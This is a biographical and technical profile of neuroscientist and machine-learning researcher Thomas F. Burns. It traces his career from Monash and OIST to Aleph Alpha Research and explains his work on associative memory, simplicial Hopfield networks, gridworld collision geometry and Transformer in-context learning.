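# Thomas F. Burns: career and research in neuroscience and machine learning

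## Who is Thomas F. Burns, and where has Burns studied and worked?

Thomas Francis Burns, usually Tom, is an Australian researcher in neuroscience and machine learning. Most of the work concerns memory: how a network of neurons, biological or artificial, can store patterns and get them back. Burns often approaches the problem through geometry and topology, the mathematics of shape and of those features of a shape that survive stretching and bending. Burns took a doctorate at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), a graduate university in Japan, in 2023, held three short research posts over the following year and a half, and has since published from Aleph Alpha Research, part of a German AI company. Burns has also written and spoken about AI safety. (Collin Burns, another AI researcher, is a different person, and so is the Tom Burns at Deakin University in Australia.)

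The fullest account of Burns's career is *Tom Burns*, a first-person web page. It circulates as a copy of Burns's personal site on a host with no visible connection to Burns, and the latest date on it is December 2024, so its dates need checking against other records. Institutional records confirm much of the account from the doctorate onward. For the earlier years, the main second source is a speaker biography, also titled *Tom Burns*, from the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit. The two accounts agree, but this is weak confirmation because speakers tend to write their own biographies.

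### Monash, Geneva and Okinawa, 2013–2023

Burns completed a Bachelor of Science with First Class Honours at Monash University, Australia, in 2013, with a thesis on how people perceive non-speech sounds. In 2014 Burns completed a Master of Bioethics, also at Monash, with a thesis on the ethics of proposed euthanasia laws in Australian jurisdictions. In 2015 Burns held a World Health Organization Bioethics Fellowship at the organisation's headquarters in Geneva, working on the ethical analysis of the response to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa.

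Burns reports returning to the laboratory in late 2015 for a research master's degree (a Master of Philosophy) at Monash. During the degree, Burns was president of the Students of Brain Research Network, and co-founded and was the first chair of the Australasian Neuroscience Society's student body.

Burns's collaborator throughout the scientific work at Monash was the neuroscientist Ramesh Rajan. *Thomas F Burns, PhD*, an entry in the user-edited academic supervision database Neurotree, lists Rajan as a supervisor from 2013 to 2017 and includes four papers that the two wrote together. The honours project led to a 2019 paper that correlates the frequency and timing features of non-linguistic sounds with how listeners describe them. A 2015 paper dealt with electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. In it, Burns and Rajan argued that multiplying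 different measures of an EEG signal's complexity together reveals previously hidden information. The other two papers, from 2021 and 2022, concern the barrel cortex, the part of a rat's brain that processes touch from the whiskers. One covers how rodents sense and process the bending of a whisker, and the other compares the timing of neurons' activity in healthy and injured animals, which was also the subject of the master's thesis. Three of the four papers came out after Burns had left for Japan.

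Burns started at OIST in 2018. Neurotree lists Erik De Schutter, Jun Tani and the mathematician Anastasiia Tsvietkova as his supervisors for 2018 only, and Tomoki Fukai from 2019 to 2023. The 2018 entries are probably laboratory rotations, in which new doctoral students try several groups before settling in one. Fukai's group, the Neural Coding and Brain Computing Unit, builds mathematical models of how brains learn and remember.

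OIST examined Burns's doctoral thesis, *Geometry and Topology in Memory and Navigation* (Burns, 2023), on 29 June 2023 and conferred the degree on 31 July. OIST's *FY2023 Annual Report* for the Fukai unit lists Burns as a doctoral student until about August. The report also lists Burns's organising roles at machine-learning conferences. Burns was diversity chair of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main meetings, in 2023, and chaired its track for very short papers in 2024. Burns was also diversity chair of the 2024 conference on AI and statistics (AISTATS) and sat on the programme committee of a 2023 workshop on associative memory and Hopfield networks.

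### From Brown to Cornell, 2023–2024

Burns next held a "Fall Semester Postdoc", a one-semester fellowship in the autumn 2023 programme on mathematics and neuroscience at the Institute for Computational and Experimental Research in Mathematics (ICERM). ICERM is a mathematics institute at Brown University, in the United States, with funding from the National Science Foundation. Burns dates the post from September to December. The participant list for ICERM's *Math + Neuroscience* gives 31 August to 31 December, though the listed visit dates may be tentative. It also gives ICERM as Burns's institution, while most participants are listed with a university.

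The programme set out to bring theoretical neuroscience closer to mathematics, whereas many neuroscience programmes try to bring theory closer to experiment. The organisers reasoned that theorists lack not only data but also some of the mathematics they need, which does not exist yet. For example, theorists often model neural networks as linear, or nearly so, because the mathematics of nonlinear networks is still poorly understood. Problems about brains have also raised new questions in geometry, topology and algebra.

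*A semester-long program at ICERM and a dynamic new hire at Carney*, an article from the Carney Institute, Brown's brain science institute, reports that more than 300 mathematicians and neuroscientists attended the ICERM programme between 6 September and 8 December, and that 66 of them stayed for the whole semester. Three workshops, each a week long, covered how the wiring of a network shapes its activity, what can be learned about the senses from topology and geometry, and how populations of neurons encode messages. Carina Curto, who led the programme with Katie Morrison, wanted it to produce a list of open problems, stated so that mathematicians could work on them without years of training in neuroscience.

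On 15 September, Burns gave a seminar there, based on the work at OIST, about using geometry to find dangerous states in gridworlds (simple grid-shaped test environments for AI). On 30 October, Burns gave a short talk there about associative memories whose stored patterns overlap. The talk presented an early version of a paper that Burns published in 2024.

In early 2024 Burns was a researcher at Timaeus, an AI safety organisation. The Foresight Institute biography also lists this as a recent affiliation. In March Burns began a postdoctoral position at Cornell University's newly established SciAI Center, so the Timaeus position lasted about two months if the two did not overlap. Neurotree lists Christopher Earls as the supervisor at Cornell. Only Burns's web page gives an end date for the Cornell position, December 2024. Neurotree still lists Cornell as the current affiliation, but later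 papers show that this is out of date.

### Aleph Alpha Research and the current role

The first of those papers, *Aleph-Alpha-GermanWeb* (Burns, Parcalabescu and colleagues, 2025), describes a large collection of German text for training language models. All eight authors list Aleph Alpha Research as their affiliation. The preprint is dated 24 April 2025 and was public by May. Its web data run up to February 2025, and assembling and testing a collection of that size takes time, so Burns probably joined early in the year, soon after leaving Cornell. No announcement of the appointment has turned up to confirm the date.

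An author's affiliation on a paper shows where they were when they wrote it, but is weak evidence of where they are now. In *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, from October 2025, Burns (2025) proposed a new way to score language models that may answer "I don't know". Burns was the sole author of this new work, and the affiliation was again Aleph Alpha Research, which is good evidence that Burns was there that autumn. The latest dated affiliation is from March 2026, on *Aleph-Alpha-GermanWeb*, the conference version of the German paper by Burns, Parcalabescu and colleagues (2026). It is weaker evidence of where Burns was that month, because the work was already a year old and authors often keep the affiliation under which they did the work.

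Burns also kept a connection with Okinawa. OIST lists Burns as a visiting researcher in Fukai's unit in its report for fiscal 2025, which covers events as late as March 2026. This role may be compatible with a job in Germany, since the report also lists Yoshifumi Nishi, another visiting researcher in the unit, as a collaborator from Toshiba.

Burns was at Aleph Alpha Research in 2025 and probably still there in early 2026, but no source from late 2026 establishes where Burns works now. Potter (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*, reported that Aleph Alpha signed a merger agreement with the Canadian AI company Cohere in September 2026, subject to regulators' approval. The combined company would keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, according to Soltys (2026), in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*. Burns's next paper could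 therefore list a different company name even if Burns never moved.

### Associative memory, Hopfield networks and attention

Burns's papers assume the reader knows three ideas, the first of which is associative memory. An associative memory retrieves a whole stored pattern when given part of it or a damaged copy, much as a few notes can bring back a song. Ordinary computer memory instead retrieves whatever is stored at a given location. The usual model of associative memory is the Hopfield network, which retrieves stored patterns "from partial or noisy cues" (Blümel, Schneider and colleagues, 2025, *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning*).

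The physicist John Hopfield published the Hopfield network in 1982 and received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for this line of work. The network is a set of neurons, each connected to all the others. Each neuron is in one of two states, +1 or −1. Each connection has a weight, which is positive if the two neurons tend to be in the same state and negative if they tend to be in opposite states. To store a pattern, the network sets each weight to the product of the two neurons' states in that pattern. To recall it, each neuron in turn multiplies every other neuron's state by the connecting weight, adds up the results, and takes the sign of the total as its new state. If the total is zero, the neuron keeps its current state.

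Three neurons are enough to see this work. Suppose the pattern to store is (+1, +1, −1). Neurons 1 and 2 agree, so w12 = +1. Neuron 3 disagrees with both, so w13 = −1 and w23 = −1. Now flip the first neuron, which gives the damaged cue (−1, +1, −1). The input to neuron 1 is

w12 × (+1) + w13 × (−1) = (+1)(+1) + (−1)(−1) = +2.

The total is positive, so neuron 1 switches back to +1 and the network has recovered the pattern. In the damaged state, the inputs to neurons 2 and 3 are both zero, so neither would have changed even if it had been updated first. Once the pattern is recovered, every neuron's input has the same sign as its state, so the network stops changing.

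Hopfield described this by giving every state of the network an energy equal to minus the sum, over all pairs of neurons, of the weight times the two states. The damaged cue has energy +1 and the stored pattern −3. No update can raise the energy, so the network moves downhill until it settles at the bottom of a valley, called an attractor. These attractors are the network's memories. Recall can go wrong because the mirror image of the stored pattern, (−1, −1, +1), also has energy −3, and a cue with two of the three neurons flipped will end up there.

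The network stores several patterns by adding up the weights for each one. The patterns interfere with one another, and beyond a certain number recall breaks down. *Emergence (2025)*, a survey of emergent behaviour across the sciences, gives the limit as about 0.14 patterns per neuron. Much later research, including some of Burns's, has been about raising that limit.

In the abstract for the October 2023 talk at ICERM, Burns describes networks whose attractors are correlated, so that one memory can lead to another and the network can represent a sequence or a set of related items. Recall can return the cued pattern, which is called auto-association, or a different pattern linked to it, which is called hetero-association.

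The third idea, attention, comes from machine learning. Most large language models are Transformers, a type of neural network built from layers of attention. A Transformer turns each piece of its input (a word or part of a word) into three lists of numbers: a query, which represents the kind of information to retrieve for that piece; a key, which represents the kind of information the piece contains; and a value, which is the content it passes on. Attention compares a query with every available key by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results to get a score. A formula called the softmax then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, strongly favouring the highest score. Attention uses these weights to return a weighted average of the values.

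This is very close to recall from an associative memory. Suppose the three-neuron pattern (+1, +1, −1) and a second pattern, (+1, −1, +1), serve as both keys and values, and the damaged cue (−1, +1, −1) is the query. The scores are +1 and −3, which the softmax turns into weights of about 0.98 and 0.02. The weighted average is roughly (1.00, 0.96, −0.96), so a single step of attention repairs the cue almost exactly.

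The resemblance is mathematically exact for modern Hopfield networks, also called dense associative memories, which have continuous states and a more sharply curved energy function. Ramsauer and colleagues showed in 2021 that their update rule has the same form as attention. The sharper energy function also lets them store far more patterns. According to *SuperLocalMemory V3 (2026)*, a paper on memory for AI agents, storage capacity grows in proportion to network size in classical Hopfield networks and exponentially in modern ones.

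It is less clear how much this explains about real brains or language models. Poggio (2026), in *Associative Memory as the Core of Intelligence in Technology and Evolution*, argues that associative memory is the central operation in both biological and artificial intelligence, but *Emergence* calls Hopfield's network a toy model that may have mattered more to computer science than to neuroscience. A shared equation does not show that a trained Transformer uses its attention layers to repair damaged patterns. A Transformer's keys and values usually differ, which makes its recall closer to hetero-association, and it can also store associations outside attention. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in AI systems, describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a small two-layer Transformer on artificial data about which symbol follows which. The network stored what it learned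 about those pairs in a weight matrix at the output of the attention block, so the associations stayed in the model after each input was gone.

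## What did Burns's doctoral research at OIST find?

Burns's thesis, *Geometry and Topology in Memory and Navigation*, contains four studies. In the abstract, Burns describes two of them as work on associative memory. One is about what different kinds of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other neurons, contribute to a network of linked memories. The other increases a network's capacity by adding connections that join more than two neurons. The navigation study is about how members of a group can move around one another safely using only local geometric information, and the methods study is about how to relate neural activity to behaviour. All four correspond to papers that Burns wrote at OIST with one or two co-authors, although the methods study is matched to a paper on neural codes only by its subject.

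### How inhibition changes the reach of recall

Remembering one thing often brings back others, and the work on inhibition concerns what controls how far this spreads. It grew out of a more abstract model from Fukai's group, described in *Multiscale representations of community structures in attractor neural networks* (Haga and Fukai, 2021), which extended the Hopfield network to memories with links between them. A single parameter sets the scale of recall. Haga and Fukai interpreted it as a balance between local inhibition, which acts on the neurons of one memory, and global inhibition, which acts on all neurons. Unlike the brain, the model did not have separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons.

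In *Multiscale and Extended Retrieval of Associative Memory Structures in a Cortical Model*, Burns, Haga and Fukai (2022) rebuilt the idea with separate populations of excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Their standard network has 4,000 excitatory neurons, 500 global inhibitory neurons and 500 local ones. Each memory is a group of about 40 excitatory neurons, with about 10 local inhibitory neurons attached. Excitatory neurons connect to others in the same memory and in neighbouring memories. In the simplest arrangement, 100 memories form a closed chain, so each has two neighbours.

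The parameter c sets how much of the inhibition is local rather than global, from none at c = 0 to all at c = 1. In each trial, Burns and colleagues stimulated one memory for 80 milliseconds, let the network settle until 500 milliseconds, and measured how far along the chain the memories' activity stayed correlated. This range was about 5 memories with only global inhibition, roughly doubled at c = 0.6, and reached 20 at c = 0.7. The excitatory connections followed the same rule throughout, so changing the balance of inhibition could widen recall without any new learning.

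Global inhibition makes memories compete because it suppresses every neuron more strongly as the network's total activity rises, and only the most active memories persist. Local inhibition suppresses each memory according to that memory's own activity, so several linked memories can stay active together.

Burns and colleagues also tried four more complicated arrangements of memories, including a map of friendships in a karate club and a floor plan with four rooms. In the Tutte graph, a standard example from graph theory, three clusters meet at a central point like paths at a junction. With mostly global inhibition (c = 0.1), stimulating the central memory activated all three clusters, and then one gradually took over. At c = 0.525, the activity stayed as widespread as it was at the start. Burns and colleagues suggest that an animal could use such a state to keep its options open while it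 decides where to go. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from example trials. In another comparison, they also report that activity from the same central memory spread less widely at c = 0.525.

The fourfold increase is also near the limit of what the model can do. By the paper's estimate, stable recall at c = 0.7 required a network four times the standard size, with about 160 excitatory neurons per memory, while most groups that experimenters have recorded contain only tens of neurons. Above 0.7, recall was noisy even with 128,000 excitatory neurons. The model also recalls memories faster than brains seem to, and wider recall comes with stronger correlations between memories, which reduce the number a network can store. Burns and colleagues speculate that inhibitory neurons containing the protein parvalbumin play the local role and those containing somatostatin play the global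 one. Experimenters could test this.

### Simplicial Hopfield networks

In an ordinary Hopfield network, every connection joins two neurons. Burns and Fukai (2023), in *Simplicial Hopfield Networks*, added setwise connections, which join three or more. The learning rule hardly changes. For any set of neurons σ, the weight is

w(σ) = (1/N) × Σ ξ(σ),

where N is the number of neurons in the network, ξ(σ) is the product of the states of the neurons in σ in one stored pattern, and the sum runs over all stored patterns. For a pair this is the ordinary Hopfield rule, scaled by 1/N. The energy is

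E = −Σ w(σ) × S(σ),

where S(σ) is the product of the neurons' current states and the sum runs over every set in the network. To update, a neuron takes each set it belongs to, multiplies the set's weight by the states of the other members, adds up the results and takes the sign of the total.

Triples can give a stored pattern lower energy than its mirror image, which pairs alone cannot do. For example, leaving out the factor 1/N, pairs give the three-neuron pattern (+1, +1, −1) and its mirror image (−1, −1, +1) the same energy, −3. Adding the triple, which has weight (+1)(+1)(−1) = −1, lowers the energy of the stored pattern to −4 and raises that of the mirror image to −2. The mirror image is still an attractor, but a shallower one.

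The sets form a simplicial complex, so if a set is included, all its subsets are too. A triangle of three neurons therefore includes its three edges and three corners. Burns and Fukai considered hypergraphs, which allow any collection of sets, but chose simplicial complexes because the relations between large and small sets are better defined and the mathematics is more mature. They also argue that the rule suits biology, since neurons close enough to share a setwise connection are probably close enough to connect in pairs.

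Adding triples to a network gives it more weights to store information in, so its capacity would be expected to increase. The more interesting test holds the number of weights fixed. Four neurons have six possible pairs (12, 13, 14, 23, 24 and 34) and four possible triples (123, 124, 134 and 234). A network limited to six connections could use all the pairs, or three pairs and three triples, such as 12, 23, 34, 123, 124 and 234. The triple 124 requires the edges 14 and 24 to exist in the complex, but neither is among those six connections. Burns and Fukai keep such edges in the complex and set their weights to zero. A zero weight has no effect on the network, so in these tests the simplicial structure is mainly a way of organising the connections.

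The main simulations used 100 neurons, which have 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible triples. Every network had 4,950 weighted connections, chosen at random where there was a choice. Burns and Fukai stored between 5 and 30 random patterns, started each network in a random state, let it settle, and measured the overlap between the final state and the closest stored pattern. An overlap of 1 is perfect recall. These are the averages over 100 runs:

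| Connections | 5 patterns | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 75% pairs, 25% triples | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Half and half | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| 25% pairs, 75% triples | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| All triples | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.53 |

The network with 25% pairs did best at heavy loads. Triples alone worked well for a few patterns but did worse than even the pairwise network at 30. Adding connections among four neurons improved results further within the same budget, and one such mixture scored 1.00 at every load. But a network with only four-neuron connections did worse than pairs from 10 patterns onward, so the benefit comes from mixing connections of different sizes, not simply from using larger sets.

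In *What makes a neural network remember?*, a press release about the paper, OIST reports the researchers' estimate that the new network works "more than doubly as well" as a traditional one. No recall score in the table doubles, and the biggest relative improvement over the pairwise network is about 50%, at 15 and 20 patterns, so the claim makes more sense as a statement about capacity. The best mixture in the table scores 0.87 with 30 patterns, which is 0.3 patterns per neuron and a little over twice the theoretical pairwise limit of about 0.14. This comparison is loose, since the limit applies to very large networks and 0.87 is not perfect recall. The pairwise network scores 0.87 with only 5 patterns, so at the same recall score the mixture holds six times as many.

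The scores have some limits. They measure whether a network started from a random state reaches any of its memories, whereas associative memory usually means recovering a particular memory from a damaged cue. Low scores are also hard to interpret, because the formula that Burns and Fukai give should score unrelated patterns close to 0, but their plot of the same results marks chance at 0.5. And although the networks have the same number of weights, each neuron takes part in 99 connections in the pairwise network and about 136 in the best mixture, because a triple involves three neurons.

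It is also unclear how much the topology matters. Burns and Fukai attribute the improvement to topology because the number of parameters stays the same. But when they counted the holes in each network's complex, a standard topological measurement, they found no significant correlation with recall after correcting for multiple comparisons. The proportion of pairs to triples clearly did matter. Theory does not settle the question either, because nobody had proved a capacity for mixtures with most of the connections missing. Earlier work had covered networks with every possible triple, showing that the number of patterns they can store grows with the square of the number of neurons.

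Burns and Fukai also tested modern Hopfield networks with continuous states, the kind whose update rule matches attention. The networks stored images and had to recall them from copies with random noise added. With 1,000 images stored, the results depended heavily on how the network measured similarity. One measure was the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between pixels. With it, the mixture with 75% triples raised the share of images recalled from 70% to 90% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and from 63% to 84% on the harder Tiny ImageNet. On handwritten digits, pairwise networks already recalled everything. They also tried similarity measures that apply to whole sets of neurons. The best of these, which is related to the volume of a shape, reached 92% on Tiny ImageNet.

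Attention, however, scores queries against keys using the dot product. With this measure, the same mixture improved recall from 50% to 68% on CIFAR-10, but every network scored zero on Tiny ImageNet. OIST suggests that the findings could make tools such as ChatGPT more robust. The results give a reason to try setwise attention, but they don't yet show that it improves a language model, because Burns and Fukai did not train a Transformer.

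Biology originally motivated the research. Neurons receive signals on branching structures called dendrites, where nearby inputs can interact in complex ways, and star-shaped cells called astrocytes can influence many connections at once. Describing only pairs of neurons misses these effects. Burns asked why biology would have this complexity, and told OIST that "memory capacity might be a reason." The simulations support that possibility by showing that a mixture of pairwise and setwise connections can store more than pairwise connections alone with the same number of weights, which would be useful to a brain. However, the simulations contain no dendrites or astrocytes, and Burns and Fukai acknowledge that real setwise connections are almost certainly not random. Connections in these networks also have the same strength in every direction, which is not normally true in brains. Extra neurons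 with only pairwise connections can reproduce the effect of setwise ones, so finding setwise effects in a brain would not reveal what produces them.

### Detecting danger in gridworlds

A gridworld is a board of square cells on which agents, such as simulated robots, move one cell at a time. Burns studied gridworlds with Robert Tang, a mathematician at Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University and a former postdoctoral researcher at OIST. *Detecting Danger in Gridworlds Using Gromov’s Link Condition* (Burns and Tang, 2023) represents all the possible arrangements of a board as a single geometric space called a state complex, a construction by Abrams, Ghrist and Peterson.

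In a state complex, each arrangement of the board is a point, and a line joins two points if a single move turns one arrangement into the other. If two agents can each make a move without interfering with the other, there are four possible arrangements: neither has moved, only the first has, only the second has, or both have. These are the corners of a square, which the construction fills in because the order of the moves makes no difference. Three independent moves give a solid cube, and larger numbers give higher-dimensional cubes.

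In the original construction, an agent that walks around an empty block of four cells traces a square with a hole in the middle, even though nothing is in the way. Burns and Tang filled in this square too and called the movement a dance. The new space better represents the shape of the room and how agents can move around one another, but it can also have geometric defects, which Gromov's Link Condition detects.

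The condition requires that, at each point of the space, any moves that fit together in pairs also fit together all at once. For example, when three squares meet at a corner like three faces of a box, the corner passes if the box is solid and fails if it is hollow. A space that passes everywhere has no outward bulges of this sort, which gives it properties that geometers value, such as well-behaved shortest paths.

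The condition can fail when two agents are a knight's move apart. For example, agent A might be in column 0, row 0, and agent B in column 2, row 1. A can step right or up, and together these steps belong to a dance that passes through the cell at column 1, row 1. B can step left into that same cell. B's step doesn't interfere with either of A's steps alone, so any two of the three moves fit together. But all three can't be combined, because A's dance needs a cell that B may have entered, so the cube is missing and the condition fails.

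A similar failure occurs when the agents are two steps apart along a diagonal (a bishop's move in chess). Each agent then has a possible dance that uses the cell between them. OIST's *Enter the Gridworld* reports that Burns and Tang proved these are the only two cases in which agents cause a defect. They had hoped to show that there were no defects, but they "found heaps of these little annoyances", as Burns put it. They then looked for a meaning and noticed that the defects came just before possible collisions.

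OIST says the defects match exactly where agents could collide, but the theorem implies that they miss some possible collisions. For example, two agents on opposite sides of a single empty cell could both step into it, but they are neither a knight's move nor a bishop's move apart, so there is no defect. Those two steps already conflict as a pair, whereas the Link Condition detects cases where every pair of moves looks safe but the combination is unsafe. A safety system would need to check for both kinds of conflict.

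The result is also limited to boards that contain only agents. When a gridworld includes objects for agents to push and pull, defects do not necessarily indicate danger. The published abstract restricts the claim to "agent-only cases", but the abstract of the preprint, *Detecting danger in gridworlds using Gromov's Link Condition* (2022), did not.

The theorem holds for large boards as well as small ones, because whether a defect occurs depends only on the cells near the agents. Building the whole space gets harder as boards grow, since five interchangeable agents on a 10-by-10 board have about 75 million possible arrangements. But a program can find these defects without building the space, by looking for the two chess moves directly. So for simple boards, the geometry helps more with explaining why certain positions are risky than with detecting them in practice. It could be more useful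 in environments where no such simple rule is known.

The theorem does not cover agents that move continuously, at different speeds or with imperfect information about one another, as real robots and cars do. OIST mentions warehouses, road junctions and homes as possible applications, and suggests that researchers could look for the defects in an AI system trained to avoid collisions. Burns and Tang call the work a proof of concept.

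### Neural codes

Burns also worked on reading a network's activity directly. The combinations of neurons that are active at the same time make up a combinatorial neural code. The code's algebra can reveal the shape of whatever the neurons represent, but earlier methods were so slow that researchers had applied them only to small examples. In *Efficient, probabilistic analysis of combinatorial neural codes*, Burns and Irwansyah (2022) reduced the growth in computing time from factorial to quadratic. For a problem of size 20, this reduces the number of steps from about 2.4 quintillion to 400, ignoring constant factors. Researchers could then apply the methods to large codes from both artificial and biological networks.

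## What has Burns worked on since the doctorate?

Since the doctorate, Burns's research has moved from models of memory towards language models. A 2024 paper extends the Okinawa work on linked memories to modern Hopfield networks, whose update rule matches attention. Burns then worked with Fukai and Christopher Earls, an applied mathematician and engineer at Cornell, on a change to the Transformer inspired by a memory model. At Aleph Alpha Research, Burns was first author on a more practical project, a large German dataset for training language models.

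### Linking memories with a graph

In 1988 the neuroscientist Yasushi Miyashita reported an experiment in which monkeys saw random fractal patterns, always in the same order. Neurons that responded to one pattern also tended to respond to its neighbours in the series, and the effect faded over about six places. Because the patterns were random, the monkeys' brains had apparently linked them by order rather than appearance.

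In *Semantically-correlated memories in a dense associative model*, Burns (2024) built a network that can link its memories in any arrangement, whatever those memories contain. Each memory is a point in a graph, and a line joins two memories that belong together. For example, a repeating sequence forms a ring, and a group of friends forms a web.

At each step, a modern Hopfield network returns a weighted average of its stored patterns, with the most weight on those that best match its current state. Burns's model first replaces each pattern with a mixture:

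a × (the pattern) + h × (the patterns linked to it).

The number a sets the strength of auto-association, and h sets the strength of hetero-association. Each link between two memories has a weight of 1 divided by the square root of the product of their numbers of links. This weighting stops well-connected memories from dominating. The network averages the mixtures, subtracts a term based on the mean of all the patterns, and moves part of the way from its current state towards the result.

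Suppose memories A, B and C are consecutive in a ring. Every memory has two links, so each link has weight 1/√(2 × 2) = 1/2. If the state is so close to B that the softmax gives B nearly all the weight, the mixture is aB + (h/2)A + (h/2)C. With a = 1 and h = 0, this is B. With both at 0.5, it is half B and a quarter each of A and C. With a = −1 and h = 2, it is A + C − B, so the network moves away from B towards A and C, which then activate their own neighbours.

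From the network's energy function, Burns derived four modes of recall:

| Strengths | Mode | What the network recalls |
|---|---|---|
| a > 0, h = 0 | Auto-association | The cued memory |
| a > 0, h > 0 | Narrow hetero-association | The cued memory and those near it |
| −h < a < 0 | Wide hetero-association | Many linked memories |
| a < −h, h > 0 | Neutral quiescence | None |

A negative value of a is "anti-Hebbian". Hebbian learning strengthens the connections between neurons that are active together, and anti-Hebbian learning weakens them. Burns took this idea from research on inhibition, including the earlier cortical model in which the balance of inhibition set the range of recall.

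When a and h are both positive, the network mixes the two kinds of association and cannot recall a linked memory without also partly recalling its neighbours. The usual definition of capacity, the number of patterns a network can recover cleanly, therefore doesn't fit. Burns's analysis does not quantify how many memories the model can usefully hold.

Burns ran all the simulations on a laptop, mostly with 1,000 neurons. In a ring of 30 memories, changing a and h varied the range of recall between zero and about six links. One choice of strengths matched Miyashita's monkey data almost perfectly (R² = 0.997). The match is weak evidence that brains work this way, since Burns chose the strengths to fit the data and many models could produce a smoothly falling curve. On the karate club's friendship network, different strengths revealed groups of different sizes, including some smaller than the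 two halves the club eventually split into.

Burns also tested the network on video, storing 50 frames, linking each to the next, and starting it at the first frame. Successive frames often look alike, so recall tended to stick or lag. A negative a helps because it pushes the network away from the frame it has just recalled. On a second video, the network recalled the sequence without skips or delays only at a = −2, h = 3.

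The last experiment used the family tree of the Simpsons to build a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between fixed states in response to inputs. Three-quarters of the neurons represented a character, and the rest could hold a relation such as "husband". When the network was in the state for Marge, adding "husband" moved it to Homer. Adding "brother" then returned it to Homer, because it had no memory for Homer's brother. Burns concludes that the model can simulate any finite automaton. The method of storing one memory for each state and each labelled move does look general, but the family tree is small, and without a measure of capacity it is hard to know how large an automaton the network could hold.

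In the paper, Burns also suggests studying language models by checking whether trained Transformers contain graphs of linked memories that reflect their training data. Attention resembles hetero-association, but a Transformer could in principle learn keys and values that correspond, and so perform auto-association or a mixture of the two. The experiments did not include a Transformer.

### A memory model of in-context learning

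Burns, Fukai and Earls (2024) studied the connection with Transformers directly in *Associative memory inspires improvements for in-context learning*. The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. It begins with a simple test of in-context learning. The input is a series of pairs, each an object followed by its label, and both are lists of random numbers. The last pair repeats an earlier one, but the object is slightly altered and the label is missing and must be filled in.

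The researchers first solved this with a single step of attention and no training. They set each token's key and query to a weighted average of the token and the one before it:

(a × previous token + current token) / (a + 1), with a = 2.

(This a is unrelated to the one in the graph model.) The value is the token itself. The blank token at the end has a key of zero, and its query contains only the object before it.

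For example, take the input o1, l1, o2, l2, o1, with a blank where the final l1 should be. The query is two-thirds of o1. The key at the first l1 is (2 × o1 + l1)/3. If each object has length 1 and different tokens barely overlap, this key scores 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The keys at the two copies of o1 contain one-third of o1, so they score 2/9. The keys at o2 and l2 score about zero. The first l1 therefore matches best, and attention returns its value, which is the missing label.

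In this example, the previous token needs the larger weight because the correct position scores a times as high as the positions of o1 itself, so at a = 1 they would tie. Burns and colleagues found practically perfect performance once a reached 1.5, if the network picked the single highest score instead of using the softmax. The method worked equally well on inputs of 10 to 1,000 tokens, as long as each token was represented by at least 50 numbers. They designed the keys and queries by hand, so the result shows that one layer of attention is enough for the task, but not that a Transformer would learn the method.

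### Passing values between layers

In the memory model, the values are the original input, whereas a Transformer multiplies its input by a learned matrix to get them. Burns and colleagues first tried removing that matrix, which hurt performance and made training unstable. They then kept it and added a shortcut from the layer before:

V2 = W2X + V1.

Here X is the input to the layer, W2 is the learned matrix, and V1 is the list of values from the first layer. The second layer can compute new values, but it also receives those from the first. The change adds no learned parameters. Transformers already have a "residual stream", which adds each layer's output to its input, and the researchers call their change a "residual value stream".

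They tested it on the same task in a Transformer with two attention layers, training each version from four random starting points. For comparison, they also tried passing on queries or keys. The table gives the average training snapshot at which accuracy first passed 95% on two tests of in-context learning:

| What the first layer passes on | New objects and labels | Familiar objects, new labels |
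|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard) | 64.5 | 63.3 |
| Keys | 61.8 | 61.3 |
| Queries | 52.5 | 51.8 |
| Values | 49.0 | 47.8 |

Passing on values cut the training needed by about 24%. It brought no such speed-up on a test of pairs memorised during training, so the benefit was specific to in-context learning. But passing on queries also cut the training needed, by 18% to 19%, even though the memory model gives no reason to expect this. The difference between queries and values was significant on only one of the two tests. Burns and colleagues note that any such shortcut also gives the training signal another route through the network. This could account for much of the improvement, with only the remainder due to something special about values.

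The next test used small language models with 8 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. The researchers trained three standard models and three with the shortcut, then gave them unfinished sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". The standard models gave the correct name a probability of about 7%, and the models with the shortcut gave it about 41%, averaged over four sentence templates with the names in both roles. The shortcut made training about 4% slower.

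Despite this large gap, the two kinds of model had almost the same loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text overall (1.55 against 1.56 on held-out stories). The two results are compatible because choosing the right name in such sentences is a tiny part of predicting a story. The standard models also gave the wrong name a probability of only about 5%, so most of their probability went to something other than the two names. Of the probability that went to the two names, the correct one got about 59% in the standard models and 93% in the modified ones. So the shortcut seems to have helped the models choose the right person, as well as making them more likely to continue with a name at all. The size of the effect is very uncertain, though, because there were only four templates and three models of each kind. The standard models' results on the first sentence varied so much that the standard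 deviation was larger than the average.

For a larger test, Burns and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters each on about 84 billion tokens of English, one with the shortcut and one without. Training loss was again about the same. The modified model did somewhat better on ARC and OpenBookQA, which consist mainly of school science questions. The two models scored almost the same on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage.

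They report that the average improvement is statistically significant, but the test does not support a general claim about the design. It compares the two models at a series of checkpoints during training, and the critical values in the paper imply that there were 33. These are not independent, because each checkpoint develops from the one before, so a model that happened to start better could stay ahead throughout. The test therefore shows only a consistent difference between these two models. Establishing whether other models with the shortcut would also do better would require several training runs of each kind.

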